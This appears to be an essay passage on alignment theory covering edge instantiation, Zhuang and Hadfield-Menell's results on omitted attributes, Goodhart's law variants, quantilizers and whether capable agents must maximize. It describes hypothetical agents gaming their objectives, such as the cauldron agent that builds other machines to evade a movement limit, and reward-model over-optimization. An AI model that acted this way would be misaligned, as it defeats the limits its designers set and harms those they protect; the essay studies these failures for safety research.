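Arbital's *Edge instantiation* presents a related hypothesis that most objectives people might write down are maximized at an extreme the designers would find bizarre. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. A mild version occurs in linear programs such as PILOT4, where most variables are at one of their bounds.

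In one of the entry's examples, an agent has to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workplace. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which flood the workplace. This obeys the limit, because the limit doesn't cover what the other machines move.

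The designers could instead award 1 point if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so that extra water earns nothing. But if the chance of failure is 0.1%, and building more machines to refill the cauldron would reduce it to 0.01%, a maximizer will build them because doing so raises its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999.

This last step holds only if extra effort carries little or no penalty. Suppose each further precaution cuts the chance of failure to a tenth but lowers the score by 0.0001 points. The first precaution is worth taking because it gains 0.0009 points. The second gains only 0.00009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops after one. A small penalty is enough to move the maximum away from the extreme, but it has to reflect everything the designers would mind, including a flooded workplace. Arbital describes a general measure of such side effects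 as an open problem.

### What happens to things left out of the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the state s must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute k has a minimum value bₖ. The designers can include only some attributes in the proxy objective that the agent maximizes.

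Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and increase its score.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective contains only revenue and engagement, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

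| State | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the objective | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the objective from 2 to 10 helps the designers, but raising it further loses more than they gained.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means it includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing any incomplete objective eventually takes utility below any given level. Otherwise, there is at least one incomplete objective for which this isn't guaranteed.

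The condition usually holds when each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility or takes more resources to produce. For example, suppose an agent maximizes x subject to x + y ≤ 0, and utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. Utility falls from −2 at x = y = 0 to about −148 when x reaches 5 and about −22,000 when x reaches 10. If utility were x + y instead, it would stay at zero, because each gain in x would offset an equal loss in y.

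The model's strongest assumption is that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something the agent can use. But in practice, a healthy community may bring in revenue, and a system that maximizes revenue would then have a reason to protect the community, at least up to a point. The theorems also assume that the agent keeps optimizing until it reaches the highest attainable score.

The recommender also shows how a missing constraint differs from a misestimated one. If its designers require diversity and well-being to be at least 5 each, the system reaches the best state, with a total of 20. If they keep this requirement but their measurements overstate both attributes by 0.5, the true values end at 4.5 and the total is 19.9. If they leave the requirement out, both attributes fall to zero and the total is 14.1. Better measurements or a margin would correct the first mistake but not the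 second, which resembles the one at Tacoma Narrows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first requires the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is real. This requirement is hard to enforce when nobody can list the omitted attributes.

In the second, people revise the objective as the world changes. At each stage, they choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

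(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the recommender, this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for the other two, so the original objective is the right one until all four attributes reach 5. There the sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop. This works only if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it can waste resources, the only guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately. The designers must also remain able to change the objective.

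### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break its relationship to the goal.

The regressional form arises because a high score partly reflects noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus a normal error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a favourable error. This is the selection claim, and the optimizer's curse is an example of it. They describe this form as unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, using Bayesian reasoning. Both can be right, because a Bayesian correction gives an accurate expectation for the chosen option, but the proxy and the goal still differ.

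In the extremal form, optimization moves to a region where the relationship between proxy and goal is different. This form is close to the accuracy claim. The model may have been too simple from the start, like the straight line engineers fitted to a bridge's sag under light loads. Or the relationship itself may change, as when wind speed exceeds the highest value an instrument can measure correctly. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

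In the causal form, acting on the proxy changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A wind farm can slow the winds that made its site attractive, even if the original measurements were perfect. The adversarial form involves another party with different goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

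The recommender fits the extremal form best. Its objective and the true total rise together at first, then diverge as the true total declines, even though no measurement was wrong. More measurements near the starting state would not reveal this decline unless the designers also measured diversity and well-being.

How bad the outcome is depends on the errors as well as the form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether over-optimizing is useless or harmful, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy-tailed rewards. Gao and colleagues expected their experiments on reward models to miss the adversarial form, because their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy. They warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. Language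 models have become far more capable since 2022, so those curves are weak evidence about current models.

### Sampling from the top instead of maximizing

Another approach is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

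The quantilizer's probability of taking any action a is at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, its expected cost therefore satisfies

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[c under γ].

The designers don't need to know what the cost is. Suppose a disaster costs 1 and actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause one in 10,000 cases, for an expected cost of 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that, or 0.01, which means one disaster in a hundred cases. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If disasters are unrelated to the ranking, the risk stays at one in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, and if the top-ranked action is disastrous, it takes that action every time.

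Among strategies with the same cap on each action's probability, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows. A strategy that exceeds the cap for any action loses the guarantee, since all the hidden harm could come from that action.

A limit on KL divergence is weaker because it restricts only the average logarithm of the probability ratio. If disasters have probability ε under the trusted distribution, a policy can raise this to p and scale down everything else at a KL divergence of

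p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The table compares the highest chance of disaster that each limit permits:

| Chance under the trusted distribution | Cap of 100 on the ratio | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 57% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% | 28% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00000001% | 18% |

The KL column shows what the limit permits, not what training will produce. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies no action's probability by more than e^(1/β). This cap is about 55 when β = 0.25, which is tighter than the quantilizer's, but it rises to e¹⁰⁰⁰ when β = 0.001, which is too large to offer any protection.

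Best-of-n sampling also caps the chance of a disastrous answer at n times the probability for a single answer, because the chosen answer can be disastrous only if at least one of the n is. Best-of-100 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. By contrast, *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent has no useful guarantee if it maximizes its score adjusted for how likely each action is under the trusted distribution. Such an agent tends to settle on one action, and that action may carry all the hidden harm.

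### What quantilizers give up

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If ordinary actions lead to disaster 1% of the time, a factor of 100 allows disaster every time.

The cap also limits success. If only one human action in a million would accomplish a task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 accomplishes it at most once in 10,000 attempts, so it would be of little use for tasks far beyond human ability. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that the sampling takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. That seems too pessimistic for tasks people sometimes manage. If 1% of ordinary actions succeed and one in 10,000 is disastrous, the quantilizer could succeed nearly every time with at most a 1% risk of disaster.

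*When to use quantilization* shows how to choose q. Suppose the designers have left some losses out of the stated objective, and these losses average at most k under the trusted distribution. The true expected value is then at least the average score of the top fraction q minus k/q. If scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01, the guarantees are:

| Fraction q | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
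|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −6.63 |

Moderate optimization has the best guarantee here if the hidden effects are only losses. If they can be gains or losses of any size, only imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might keep the losses and discard the gains that used to balance them. If no hidden loss can exceed a fixed amount, maximizing may be best.

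MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. Ten separate choices with q = 0.01 can make some sequences of actions 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice, its expected value rises by a factor of at most 100. But that limit doesn't apply when the harm comes from the combination of actions, as when a series of harmless-looking trades crashes a market.

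Wicky and colleagues' protein experiments come fairly close to testing the idea. Sampling sequences from a network trained on real proteins worked far better than maximizing AlphaFold2's confidence, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of limiting the selection.

### Must a capable agent search for the highest score?

Nearest unblocked strategies and edge instantiation matter most for an agent that searches a vast range of plans for the highest score. One commenter on Arbital's entry doubts that anybody will build a system that maximizes something subject to a list of improvised penalties, because the design is so clearly hopeless. The commenter sees the problem as an argument against that design, not as an obstacle for every AI. The reply is that advanced agents will probably maximize something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers call it.

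Some alignment researchers go further and reject full maximization even as an idealization. They argue that an agent can use evaluations to choose a plan without making a high evaluation its goal. Suppose one haulier wants the cargo to arrive, while another earns a bonus for every load that a checking program approves. If the program wrongly approves a 60-tonne load for a 40-tonne bridge, the second haulier gains by finding the fault. The first can also make mistakes, but gains nothing from the fault and has good reason to distrust a surprisingly high limit.

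On this view, a trained agent could resemble the first haulier. It would think of a few plans from experience, compare them, and avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. If an agent estimates the value of equally good plans with independent normal errors and picks the one that looks best, the chosen plan's error averages 0.85 standard deviations with three plans and 4.9 with a million. The gap is much larger if a few plans have enormous errors, since an agent that considers only three is unlikely to come across them.

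Other researchers reply that good plans for hard tasks are rare, so finding them takes strong selection, either in training or when the agent acts. Designers then need a reason to believe that this selection favors good outcomes. An agent that pursues its goals directly may also have learned the wrong goals, and it isn't obvious that teaching the right ones is easier than building a good evaluator. The evaluator can be complex, and people can update it and have it reject suspicious plans. Arbital adds that one stage of strong optimization may be enough to produce an extreme result, even if every other stage accepts whatever is good enough.

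Experiments on trained models support part of each position. Agents trained with CPO and PID Lagrangian choose actions from a network without searching through plans, yet their critics still underestimated costs. Gao and colleagues likewise found that training against a reward model eventually lowered the gold reward, although their language models had no separate planner. An agent can therefore end up exploiting errors in its evaluations without looking for them, because training can select behaviour that exploits them. But training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries, so it may never reach the rare, extreme plans that an exhaustive search would find.
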